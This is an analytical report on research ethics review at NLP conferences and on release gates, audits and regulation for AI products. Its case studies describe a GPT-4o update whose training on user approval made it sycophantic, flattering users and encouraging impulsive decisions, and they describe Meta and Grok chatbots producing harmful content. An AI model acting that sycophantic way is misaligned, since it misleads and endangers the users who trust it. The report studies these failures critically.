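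The main objection to reviewing every project twice is that committees are already short of time and money. A second review would double the work, most of it on projects that pose little danger. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that if staff sorted the proposals first, professors would have to read only about half of them. A committee could use the time saved to review the riskiest projects again once there is a working system to test.

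## Review when a paper is submitted

By the time authors submit a paper to a conference, they have collected the data, paid the annotators and run the experiments. The conference can't undo any of this, but it can require changes to the paper or reject it. Researchers who expect an ethics review may also plan their next project more carefully.

ARR, the shared review system for ACL conferences, runs in two-month cycles. Reviewers assess a paper, and the authors can then "commit" it to a conference, whose programme chairs decide whether to accept it.

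### From the checklist to a decision

Suppose the student who paid crowdworkers to mark which forum posts sound suicidal now submits her paper. She has to complete the Responsible NLP Research checklist, which ACL Rolling Review based largely on NeurIPS's 2021 checklist, Rogers and colleagues' checklist for data, and an earlier reproducibility checklist. Of its 23 questions, the five that begin the form's sections mostly determine whether the other 18 apply.

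| Part | Who has to answer | What the 18 follow-up questions cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Everyone | The work's limitations; its potential risks |
| B | Authors who used or created code, data or models | Credit to the creators; licences; whether the use matches the intended one; personal details and offensive content; documentation; basic statistics |
| C | Authors who ran experiments | Model size and computing power; experimental set-up; how they summarised the results; software settings |
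| D | Authors who used annotators or studied people | Instructions; recruitment and pay; consent; approval by an ethics board; who the annotators were |
| E | Authors who used AI assistants | What they used them for |

Authors answer each checklist question "yes", "no" or "not applicable". After a "yes" they say which section of the paper has the information, and after a "no" they explain why it is missing. A "no" is not grounds for rejection. ACL Rolling Review accepts, for example, that authors couldn't find a dataset's licence. Most of the questions are about what the paper reports, so a student who paid her workers $3 an hour can truthfully answer "yes" to the question about pay if her paper gives the figure and discusses whether it was adequate. However, ACL Rolling Review's call for papers lists incomplete or misleading checklists among the common reasons for desk rejection, which means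 rejection without a full review.

In the first week, an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of up to a dozen papers, reads the author's answers and decides whether to flag the paper for ethics review. The paper's three reviewers can also flag it. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, the ethics review takes place at the same time as the scientific review, so if an area chair flags a paper only when summing up the reviews, it is generally too late for that cycle.

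Whoever flags a paper has to give a reason. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) explain in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that neither the use of annotators nor a sensitive topic is enough. Material that could traumatise the annotators may be, so the student's paper is a reasonable candidate. They also ask reviewers not to flag a paper merely because its handling of consent or copyright looks inadequate. The reviewer has already found that problem and can raise it with the authors directly. This saves time, but it leaves questions of consent to reviewers chosen for their knowledge of technical subjects such as parsing.

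Ethics chairs then sort the flags, many of which are useless. Alikhani and Prabhakaran complain that a huge majority arrive with no justification, or with "None" or "No ethical concerns" given as the reason. The chairs for ACL 2025 aimed to do this sorting within 48 hours, according to ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*.

The remaining papers go to ethics reviewers, preferably in a different country from the authors, which makes it harder for the reviewers' own governments or employers to pressure them. Reviewers must connect each problem to the ACL's code of ethics and suggest how the authors could address it. The ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* include examples of bad reviews. In one, the reviewer faults authors for paying less than the British minimum wage, which is not a global standard. In another, the reviewer notes only that the paper has no IRB approval, though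 IRBs are an American institution. A good reviewer of the student's paper might ask how she protected the workers, and whether anyone could find a post's author by searching for its text.

The same document defines a substantial ethical issue as an "increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. This keeps reviewers from imposing their personal standards, but it also means that a bad practice can pass because it is common. For example, if most teams scrape forums without telling anyone, a team that does so is within the norms.

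Finally, the ethics chairs send their recommendations to the programme chairs, who may accept the paper, reject it or accept it with conditions. At NAACL 2021, the organisers offered to read revised versions of conditionally accepted papers before the final deadline. A paper that hadn't met its conditions by then would not appear. The student might have to delete usernames from her dataset and report what she paid the workers, but they would already have read the posts.

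### How many papers the review stops

NAACL 2021, which ran its own ethics review, has published the most detailed account of the results. Reviewers flagged 143 of the 1,797 main-track papers (8%) and 13 more in the industry and demonstration tracks. The ethics chairs removed the spurious flags, which left 113 papers for a committee of 38 reviewers from 22 countries. The committee reviewed all of them, including papers that were going to be rejected on scientific grounds, so that their authors could also learn from the review.

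Only 30 of those papers were still under consideration when the ethics chairs made their recommendations. They recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 if changes were made, and rejecting 4 on ethical grounds. The track chairs made the final decisions, and the ethics chairs didn't know whether any of these papers would have been rejected anyway. The ethics review therefore blocked at most 4 of nearly 2,000 papers.

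ACL keeps a table of such counts, which the ethics chairs of each conference fill in themselves.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Accepted on conditions | Rejected, or recommended for rejection, on ethical grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
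| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 (see below) | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | Not given |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The chairs evidently didn't all count the same things. The 51 papers for ACL 2024 are those with minor or major issues, whatever happened to them later. The two EMNLP 2023 papers recommended for rejection were not ultimately rejected for ethical reasons. The table above leaves out EMNLP 2021, whose entry lists 145 conditional acceptances from only 76 reviewed papers. The counts also omit papers that ordinary reviewers rejected over ethics, as happened at ACL-IJCNLP 2021, where the ethics chairs chose not to interfere.

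Even so, rejections on ethical grounds are rare. ACL 2025 had more than 8,300 submissions, according to ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), so its ten rejections were about one in every 830 papers. EMNLP 2020 rejected an unusually high share of its flagged papers, six of 15. Its ethics chairs became involved only after the reviewing, so they probably saw only the most worrying papers.

Flagging is also inaccurate. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) record that only 75 of that year's 391 flagged papers needed a full ethics review, so about four in five flags were false alarms. Nobody knows how many papers should have been flagged but weren't. A conference could estimate this by sending a random sample of unflagged papers to its ethics reviewers, but none of these counts includes such a sample.

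The same report follows the papers after their ethics review, which few others do:

- Four had problems serious enough for the chairs to recommend rejection. The authors of one committed it to ACL anyway, and the conference rejected it.
- Another 26 had major issues (27 elsewhere in the report). Authors committed seven of these, and the conference rejected four and accepted three.
- Of 24 with minor issues, authors committed 19, and the conference accepted 12.

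The conference accepted the three papers with major issues because of the authors' responses and the senior area chairs' recommendations. The authors may have fixed the problems, though the ethics chairs still repeated their concerns. The larger gap is the 22 papers with major issues or worse that never reached ACL. Their authors may have revised them, given up, or gone to another conference. Within ARR, authors can't escape a critical review by withdrawing a paper and resubmitting it as new, but a conference outside ARR may never learn of the review.

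At EACL 2026, the ethics chair first met the programme chairs after authors had received their decisions, and only then learned that the conference had accepted no papers conditionally. Some area chairs may have taken the 49 ethics reviews into account. If none did, nobody acted on the reviews, and the conference had no ethics checkpoint that year.

Reviewers' findings can be useful even when they come too late to prevent a violation. The ACL 2024 chairs discuss MIMIC, a collection of hospital records that researchers can use only after signing an agreement that forbids sending them to outside services such as ChatGPT. If a reviewer notices that a team has already sent the records to such a service, the reviewer can still warn the team and make the rule better known.

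### How far ahead reviewers may look

NAACL's ethics reviewers had to consider both the research process and "the potential impact of the technology developed", but the ACL Ethics Committee's current guidance for organisers limits ethics chairs to problems in how researchers did the work and excludes "future uses beyond what authors discuss". At NAACL, a reviewer could have objected that employers might use the student's classifier to screen applicants' posts for signs of depression. Under the current guidance, she could object only if the student had discussed such a use.

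The narrower scope makes sense because a reviewer can imagine a harmful use for almost any method, and two reviewers will probably imagine different ones. Authors can show how they got consent or what they paid, but they can't show that nobody will misuse a classifier. The American rule against weighing long-range effects has a similar justification.

But the limit favours authors who don't mention applications. If a student writes that employers might want her classifier, an ethics reviewer can question that use, but not if she leaves applications out of her paper. The checklist discourages this omission by requiring all authors to say whether they discussed risks, and the guidance on that question covers surveillance, misuse and harm to vulnerable groups.

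The ACL's documents are inconsistent about the limit. *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* restricts ethics chairs to the conduct of the research, but its list of problems for reviewers includes a failure to consider how applications could harm people. In one of its model reviews, the reviewer criticises a system that could identify someone as gay, rightly or wrongly, sees no way to avoid the harm, and suggests that the authors promise not to release the model, data or code. The call for papers also lets organisers reject work whose authors have "inadequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns". A determined reviewer could therefore probably object to an obvious future use, but a reviewer who had read only the guidance for organisers would not object to the same paper.

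A better rule would separate a system's intended use from uses that someone might find for it later. Reviewers can reasonably ask about the intended use even if the authors avoid the subject, but they would need strong evidence before holding authors responsible for later uses.

### Do authors take the checklist seriously?

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to an older form, the NLP Reproducibility Checklist, from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. The form covered matters such as model size, code and how authors had collected new data. It had little on ethics, but the study is useful evidence of how authors and reviewers treat such forms.

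Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those with only "yes" answers did worse than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors were just clicking through the form. The general trend doesn't show that the checklist improved papers, because careful researchers would both write better papers and report more details.

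The comparison with earlier papers is a little more encouraging. In 2019, before the conferences began using the checklist, Dodge, Smith and other colleagues checked 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 by hand for ten items. Eight of the ten were more common in the later accepted papers. However, the later figures rely on authors' own answers, which can overstate what they did. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, authors said they had made code available for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had checked.

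Most reviewers (77%) found the checklist at least somewhat useful, but they didn't always require papers to document their data. Of the papers that presented new data without sharing it or describing how the authors had collected it, 28.9% were accepted, compared with 39.4% of all papers. A reviewer can't judge whether the people who provided the data consented if the paper doesn't explain where the data came from.

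Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklist answers so that authors would be accountable for them. In June 2025, ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* that the checklist for every paper accepted to EMNLP that year would be published. Jinnath and Zhao's analysis of those checklists was the first study of how authors fill in the current form. They used a language model to extract the answers, and a manual check of 71 checklists found only three errors.

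Jinnath and Zhao's most worrying result is that 53% of main-track authors did not affirm that they had discussed potential risks. They describe these authors as "dismissing" the risks, which is too strong. They count 223 "no" answers, or about 12% of the 1,809 main-track papers. Most of the others in the 53% must have chosen "not applicable".

Sometimes that answer is right. A paper proving that a parsing algorithm is faster than people thought poses no obvious risk to anyone, and ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be basic research with no particular application. Even a plain "no" means only that the authors didn't discuss risks, not that they claim there are none. But it is hard to believe that over 700 of 1,809 papers in a field now dominated by large language models had no risks worth mentioning. Someone would have to read a sample of the papers to learn how many of these answers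 were reasonable.

Some "yes" answers are also unreliable. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical matters, so the share of papers that discuss risks could be lower than 47%. Other authors made their answers difficult to check by citing the same few sections for many questions. In the worst case, more than 40 references led to fewer than five sections.

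The second main finding is that 44.9% of the 2,074 justifications for answering "no" in the main track were inadequate by Jinnath and Zhao's standard. Authors left 213 blank and wrote at most about ten words in another 721. A blank is a clear failure, and the risk question had the highest share of blanks (17.1%, or about 38 papers).

Length is a poor test for the rest. An appendix to the study gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, but at eight words it would count as inadequate. ACL Rolling Review's own model answer, about being unable to find a dataset's licence, passes with 12 words, while "we could not find the licence" gives the same reason and would fail. A long, irrelevant answer would pass. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is a basic measure and that people should judge the answers by hand. It is therefore odd that they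 recommend a minimum word count, which authors could meet by padding.

They also looked for contradictions, such as authors who said they had used no code, data or models and then reported documenting them. The abstract says 6% of checklists had a contradiction, but the results section reports contradictions in 15.5% of main-track papers (281) and 18.1% of papers in Findings, the ACL's second tier of accepted papers. The combined rate would be almost 17%, so the 6% must be a mistake or measure something the paper doesn't explain. The higher figures are safer to use because they come with counts for each part of the form.

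Most of these contradictions are probably slips by hurried authors who click "no", notice that the next question does apply to them, and answer it without going back. Jinnath and Zhao suggest disabling the follow-up questions after a "no". This would take almost no effort and would prevent the contradictions, but it would also hide the carelessness they reveal.

Their third suggestion, that reviewers look harder at papers whose authors don't discuss risks, would do more good but take more of the reviewers' time. Without that scrutiny, authors have little reason to work hard on the form. Other researchers have built ConfReady, which uses a language model to help authors draft their checklist answers. It may find the right section numbers more reliably than a tired author would, but it could also let authors finish the form without thinking about the risks.

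### What other conferences have tried

Computer security researchers have debated these issues for longer than NLP researchers. In one notorious case, University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately vulnerable code to the Linux project without its maintainers' consent. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied how the four leading security conferences responded to such controversies. They read 99 calls for papers, collected review forms and interviewed 20 researchers, some of whom had chaired programme or ethics committees.

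One of the four, USENIX Security, made an ethics section compulsory for 2025. Many authors were caught off guard, and the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Some of that work may have been unethical, but a missing section is no evidence of it, so many of these rejections were presumably false blocks. ARR takes the opposite approach. Its ethics section is optional, and reviewers may not flag a paper just for leaving it out. (A missing limitations section, on the other hand, means desk rejection.)

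The people Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted ethics procedures to make researchers more aware of ethics and keep unethical work from being published. Hantke and colleagues identify the field's lack of ethics education as a major obstacle, and universities are often responsible for teaching ethics. Interviewees complained that policies were complicated, differed between conferences and changed from year to year. Several warned that with more rules, researchers would merely comply, getting language models to write their ethics sections. Hantke and colleagues interviewed only 20 people, so the interviews are better evidence of which problems can occur than of how common they are.

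Hantke and colleagues recommend a body to coordinate ethics policy across security conferences, and have started a public wiki on the subject. The ACL conferences already share a code, a checklist and a review system, so their authors have less reason to complain of inconsistency. Security researchers have also proposed that authors register a study's plan before they begin, as medical researchers do. That would address the worst weakness of conference review, that it comes after the research.

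At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, reviewers and area chairs flagged 45 papers in 2025. FAccT's *review process* (2025) lists failure to mention ethics committee review as the most common reason. The ACL tells its ethics reviewers not to rely on that alone. FAccT's approach is easier to apply but can be unfair to researchers in countries that have no such committees or don't require their review.

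NeurIPS went further in 2020, requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society, good and bad. Authors could write that this didn't apply to their work. A theorist proving a result about optimisation had little to go on, and most authors had no training in predicting social effects. The next year NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which ARR later drew on. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues examined the 2020 statements and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. The NeurIPS checklist, like ARR's, is easier to complete and to compare across papers, but answering "yes" with a section number takes much less thought than writing a paragraph.

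### Should the ACL be a gatekeeper?

In 2020, Leins and colleagues doubted both that the ACL should be an ethical gatekeeper and that it had the resources to be one. The ACL has since taken on the role to some extent, but its Ethics Committee says on its website that it is "sorely lacking in enough manpower". About 4% of past submissions have had a full ethics review, and the committee recommends planning for 5%. For a conference the size of ACL 2025, that means about 415 papers, or 166 reviewers if each reads 2.5. Yet the committee's own recruiting formula produces only 66 to 100 reviewers.

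It is harder to say who should have the authority to block a paper. Leins and colleagues compare NLP with biology, where the virologist Ron Fouchier found a way to make H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The Dutch government objected to publication and made him apply for an export licence, which it later granted. Unlike a government, an ethics committee of volunteers has no legal powers and does not have to answer for its decisions. Its code is also so general that "avoid harm" could support either publishing or rejecting a controversial paper.

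One reply is that a conference doesn't need a government's authority because it isn't forbidding anything. Authors whose paper the ACL rejects can still do the research and publish it elsewhere. That is true, but it also limits what a rejection can achieve. Since February 2024, ARR has let authors post their papers publicly, under their own names, during review. If a paper explains how to extract private data from a chatbot, the method may be online for months before the ethics committee sees it, and rejecting the paper then protects nobody from it.

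A conference can withhold credit by rejecting a paper. Researchers need papers at the main conferences to get jobs and grants, so the risk of rejection gives them a reason to pay annotators properly and respect a dataset's conditions of use. Review at submission matters most for researchers whose institutions have no ethics committee, because nobody else may ever ask about these issues. Publication at a well-known conference can also turn a dataset into a standard resource that other teams use for years. Rejecting the paper makes this less likely, even if the dataset remains online.

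The ACL already turns papers away for misconduct unrelated to scientific quality. In 2026 ACL rejected papers it had already accepted, because they cited works that don't exist. Software found the suspicious references, and experts then confirmed each one. Such evidence is easy to check. It is usually harder to establish whether a team asked for consent, paid its workers or broke a data agreement, but a conference can ask the authors for documents. There are no such documents to support a prediction that a government will misuse a model in five years.

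The case for gatekeeping is therefore much stronger when authors have done wrong in their research than when other people may use it to do harm. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's presumption in favour of academic freedom has some force against objections about later harms, but little against objections about the authors' own conduct, since academic freedom doesn't include a right to use people without their consent.

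Even deserved rejections can make the checklist less effective, because it depends on what authors admit, and they will admit less if they expect reviewers to punish them for it. NAACL's chairs thought a punitive process would be counterproductive for the field and preferred to use review to improve research. They pointed out that papers are rarely wholly ethical or wholly unethical. Their argument is persuasive when a team forgot to report what it paid, but less persuasive when a team lied to its participants, because no revision would change what the team did and publishing the paper would reward it.

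Conditional acceptance is usually better than rejection when authors can still fix a paper's faults. A conference could have accepted the prison-term paper on condition that the authors remove surnames and places from any data they released and describe where the records came from. If it had rejected the paper instead, the authors could have published it elsewhere with the surnames still in the data.

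## Review before and after a system is released

A company can sell a language system without submitting a paper to any conference, so ACL reviewers never see most of the products people use. The company's own release process is often the only review such a product gets. A release gate is a checkpoint in that process that can block, delay or roll back a release. Similarly, when a programmer changes a banking app, a server runs automatic tests on the new code, and a single failure can keep it from reaching customers.

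### Three gates at every stage

Catapang would extend this method from bugs to ethics by putting three gates at each of four stages. The metric gate compares a measurement with a limit the team set beforehand. The governance gate requires the team to show that it has met its legal and procedural duties. The environmental gate compares the system's energy use, water use and carbon emissions with a budget. Catapang's main example is a multilingual customer support chatbot.

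| Stage | Metric gate | Governance gate | Environmental gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Each language makes up at least 10% of the training text | Documents show rights to the data and consent | Estimated energy and water for storing and preparing the data |
| Training and alignment | Differences between groups stay within a limit | The team handles protected traits lawfully and uses a diverse group of annotators | Electricity, emissions and cooling water for each round of training |
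| Release | The average toxicity score stays below 0.05 on hostile test prompts | A person signs off on high-risk uses | Projected emissions from training and use |
| Monitoring | Replies don't drift too far; users report no more than five harms a month | Staff fix and escalate problems within agreed times | Emissions and water use while the chatbot runs |

If the chatbot fails any gate, the software stops it from moving on and records the measurement, the limit and the decision for auditors. A fair, accurate and lawful chatbot could still be kept from users because it would use too much electricity. In its checklist, by comparison, the ACL only asks authors to report the computing power they used.

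Some of the limits are hard to defend. Another of Catapang's example chatbots answers 20 million queries a month. At that scale, whether users report more than five harms depends mostly on how easy it is to complain. Catapang's other suggestion, to count harms per 10,000 interactions and weight them by severity, makes more sense.

One common metric is the demographic parity difference (DPD), the gap between the rates at which two groups get a favourable result:

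DPD = |P(favourable result | group A) − P(favourable result | group B)|

In Catapang's example, the chatbot recommends a refund in 65% of cases for one group and 55% for another, so DPD = |0.65 − 0.55| = 0.10. Catapang writes that a threshold of "DPD > 0.1" would flag this result, but 0.10 is not more than 0.1. In an automatic gate, an error like this could let a system through. Changing the rule to "0.1 or more" might not help, since computers usually store decimals inexactly and would calculate 0.65 − 0.55 as very slightly less than 0.1.

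Even a correctly written rule can mislead. If each group had only 200 customers, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.005 to 0.195, so the real difference could be negligible or nearly twice the limit. The first group may also have received more faulty goods, in which case it should get more refunds. Equalised odds, another metric that Catapang recommends, accounts for this by comparing the groups separately among customers who deserve a refund and among those who don't, but someone has to decide which customers deserve one.

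Catapang sets out a protocol for testing the gates but reports no results, so there is no evidence yet that they prevent harm. The protocol requires teams to set their thresholds before the test so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to make the gates look effective. Two reviewers would label each of 150 proposed changes and 40 incidents as safe or risky without knowing the gate's result. Catapang admits that a company could set lenient thresholds so that nothing ever fails.

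### False blocks and false passes

The protocol would measure a gate's two kinds of error as conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

False-block rate = P(block | safe)

False-pass rate = P(pass | harmful)

Suppose a company prepares 1,000 releases, 50 of which would be harmful, and its pre-release review blocks 10% of the harmless ones and passes 20% of the harmful ones.

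| | Harmful releases | Safe releases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate blocks | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Gate passes | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The gate stops four-fifths of the harmful releases and cuts their share of what reaches the public from 5% to about 1.2%. But 95 of the 135 releases it stops are safe. Product managers are correct when they complain that the gate is usually wrong to block a release, but a company that listens only to them will loosen a gate that does a lot of good.

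The company could also make the gate stricter. If that halved the false-pass rate to 10% and doubled the false-block rate to 20%, the gate would stop five more harmful releases and 95 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile only if letting one harmful release through is worse than delaying 19 safe ones, which is probably true for a chatbot that teenagers confide in but not for a tool that suggests synonyms.

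In practice, nobody knows how often reviews pass risky products or block safe ones. A company may hear from angry users about a risky product it passed, but not about a safe one it blocked. Catapang's reviewers would solve this by labelling both blocked and passed changes, though their sample of 150 may be too small. If 5% of those changes were risky, the estimated false-pass rate would depend on seven or eight cases, and one more mistake would raise it by 12 to 14 percentage points.

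### OpenAI releases an update that its testers doubted

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine family's lawsuit. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and described its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

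The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran automatic tests and safety evaluations, had expert testers converse with it, and tried it with a small number of users. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time.

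The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the test and trial results, despite the testers' vague unease.

The check before release failed because it relied on the wrong evidence. The trial measured whether people liked the replies, which is a poor way to detect a model that is too eager to please them. The testers also lacked the power to stop the release, but a veto might not have been enough, since they hadn't identified what was wrong. Monitoring after release worked better. OpenAI watched how people were using the model, saw the problem within two days, changed the chatbot's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on the Monday.

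OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the user trial goes well and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes address the right fault, but they will also block some launches unnecessarily, because experienced testers sometimes dislike a harmless new style. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the episode with OpenAI's earlier public promise of "rigorous measurement", so it makes sense to judge the new promises by later releases.

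### Meta's approved rules and automated reviews

Meta formally approved rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Reuters reported on the rules in August 2025 in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*. They were in an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what staff and contractors should accept from the chatbots when building and training them.

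According to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He acknowledged that Meta had not yet revised other passages Reuters had raised. By the end of September, revised guidelines barred romantic roleplay with minors, according to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025).

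This review lacked independence. The reviewers had the text of the rules and the authority to reject it, but they all worked for the company whose product they were judging. If Stone is right, they approved rules that contradicted Meta's own policies. Perhaps they hadn't read every example in such a long document, and outsiders might have missed the passages too. Still, Meta removed the passages less than two weeks after reporters asked about them, which its own review had not led it to do.

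Meta was also changing how it reviews new products. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reports, based on internal documents, that software would soon handle up to 90% of risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a new feature before it could go to billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, though the team can ask for it and projects with new risks may get it.

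Meta says that it automates only low-risk decisions, keeps people for "novel and complex issues" and audits what the software decides. However, the documents show that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The company said that technology could now handle routine processes, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025).

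There is a reasonable case for automating some reviews. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work, though she wanted people to check the systems. Assessors who no longer have to approve minor changes, such as a new button colour, have more time to review products such as a chatbot aimed at teenagers.

But the new process makes review less independent, because the people who want to launch a product answer the questions about it, confirm that they have dealt with the risks and often decide whether a human reviewer looks at it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises. NPR did not link the change to any particular harmful launch. Meta's audits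 could show how many products the software wrongly approves, if the auditors examine the products as well as the questionnaires.

### A change that skipped review at xAI

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. A company can change the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, so a one-sentence edit can alter the model's behaviour even after months of review.

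Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a largely unfounded claim, even when they had asked about unrelated topics such as business software. Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee, though the company didn't name anyone. In a statement that appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI admitted that the change had bypassed the existing review of prompts.

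An employee could skip xAI's review and put a change to Grok live. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also describes an earlier unapproved change to Grok's prompt, in February. After the May incident, xAI promised to make the review impossible to skip, publish Grok's system prompts and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

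In July, Grok praised Hitler. xAI blamed a faulty update that had exposed Grok to extremist posts on X, according to NDTV's *We deeply apologise*. Whether or not anyone had reviewed the update, it stayed active for 16 hours, a long time given that xAI had promised constant monitoring. Publishing Grok's prompts lets outsiders notice a suspicious instruction, but usually only after it has taken effect.

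### New York's hiring audits

In all these cases the company could decide how strict its own review would be. New York City took part of that decision away from employers with Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions, such as a program that ranks CVs. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

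The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which makes the women's impact ratio 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators often use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

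The DPD in this example is 0.10, the same as for Catapang's refunds, but the DPD and the impact ratio can diverge sharply. If the tool advanced 5% of men and 1% of women, the women's impact ratio would be only 0.2, while the DPD would be 0.04, within Catapang's limit. The ratio is therefore more informative when few applicants succeed.

The city's law can stop employers from using an unaudited tool, but it doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law also gives employers with bad results a reason not to publish them, because a federal regulator or a rejected applicant could use the figures against them. The fine for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a discrimination case could cost far more.

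Employers can also largely decide whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely solely on the software's output, give it more weight than any other factor or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer using a CV-ranking program could therefore avoid the audit by giving the ranking no more weight than an interview.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not use such software, some may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, and some may have emailed applicants the notice. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

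Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all of that software ranks people. Most of the published results satisfied the four-fifths rule, but applicants often don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. Suppose another 50 people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected them all. In the worst case, all 50 were women and the women's true impact ratio would be 0.53, not 0.8. An auditor without the data can't rule that out.

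In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city's enforcement agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

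New York City has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells these audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.) A public register of audits would help, and so would letting the agency inspect employers without waiting for a complaint. Neither would stop an employer from using a biased tool after a proper audit. Preventing that would require a minimum standard.

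### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, goes further than New York's law because it sets requirements for the system itself. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, which include software for hiring, education, law enforcement and border control. It sets almost no requirements for spam filters.

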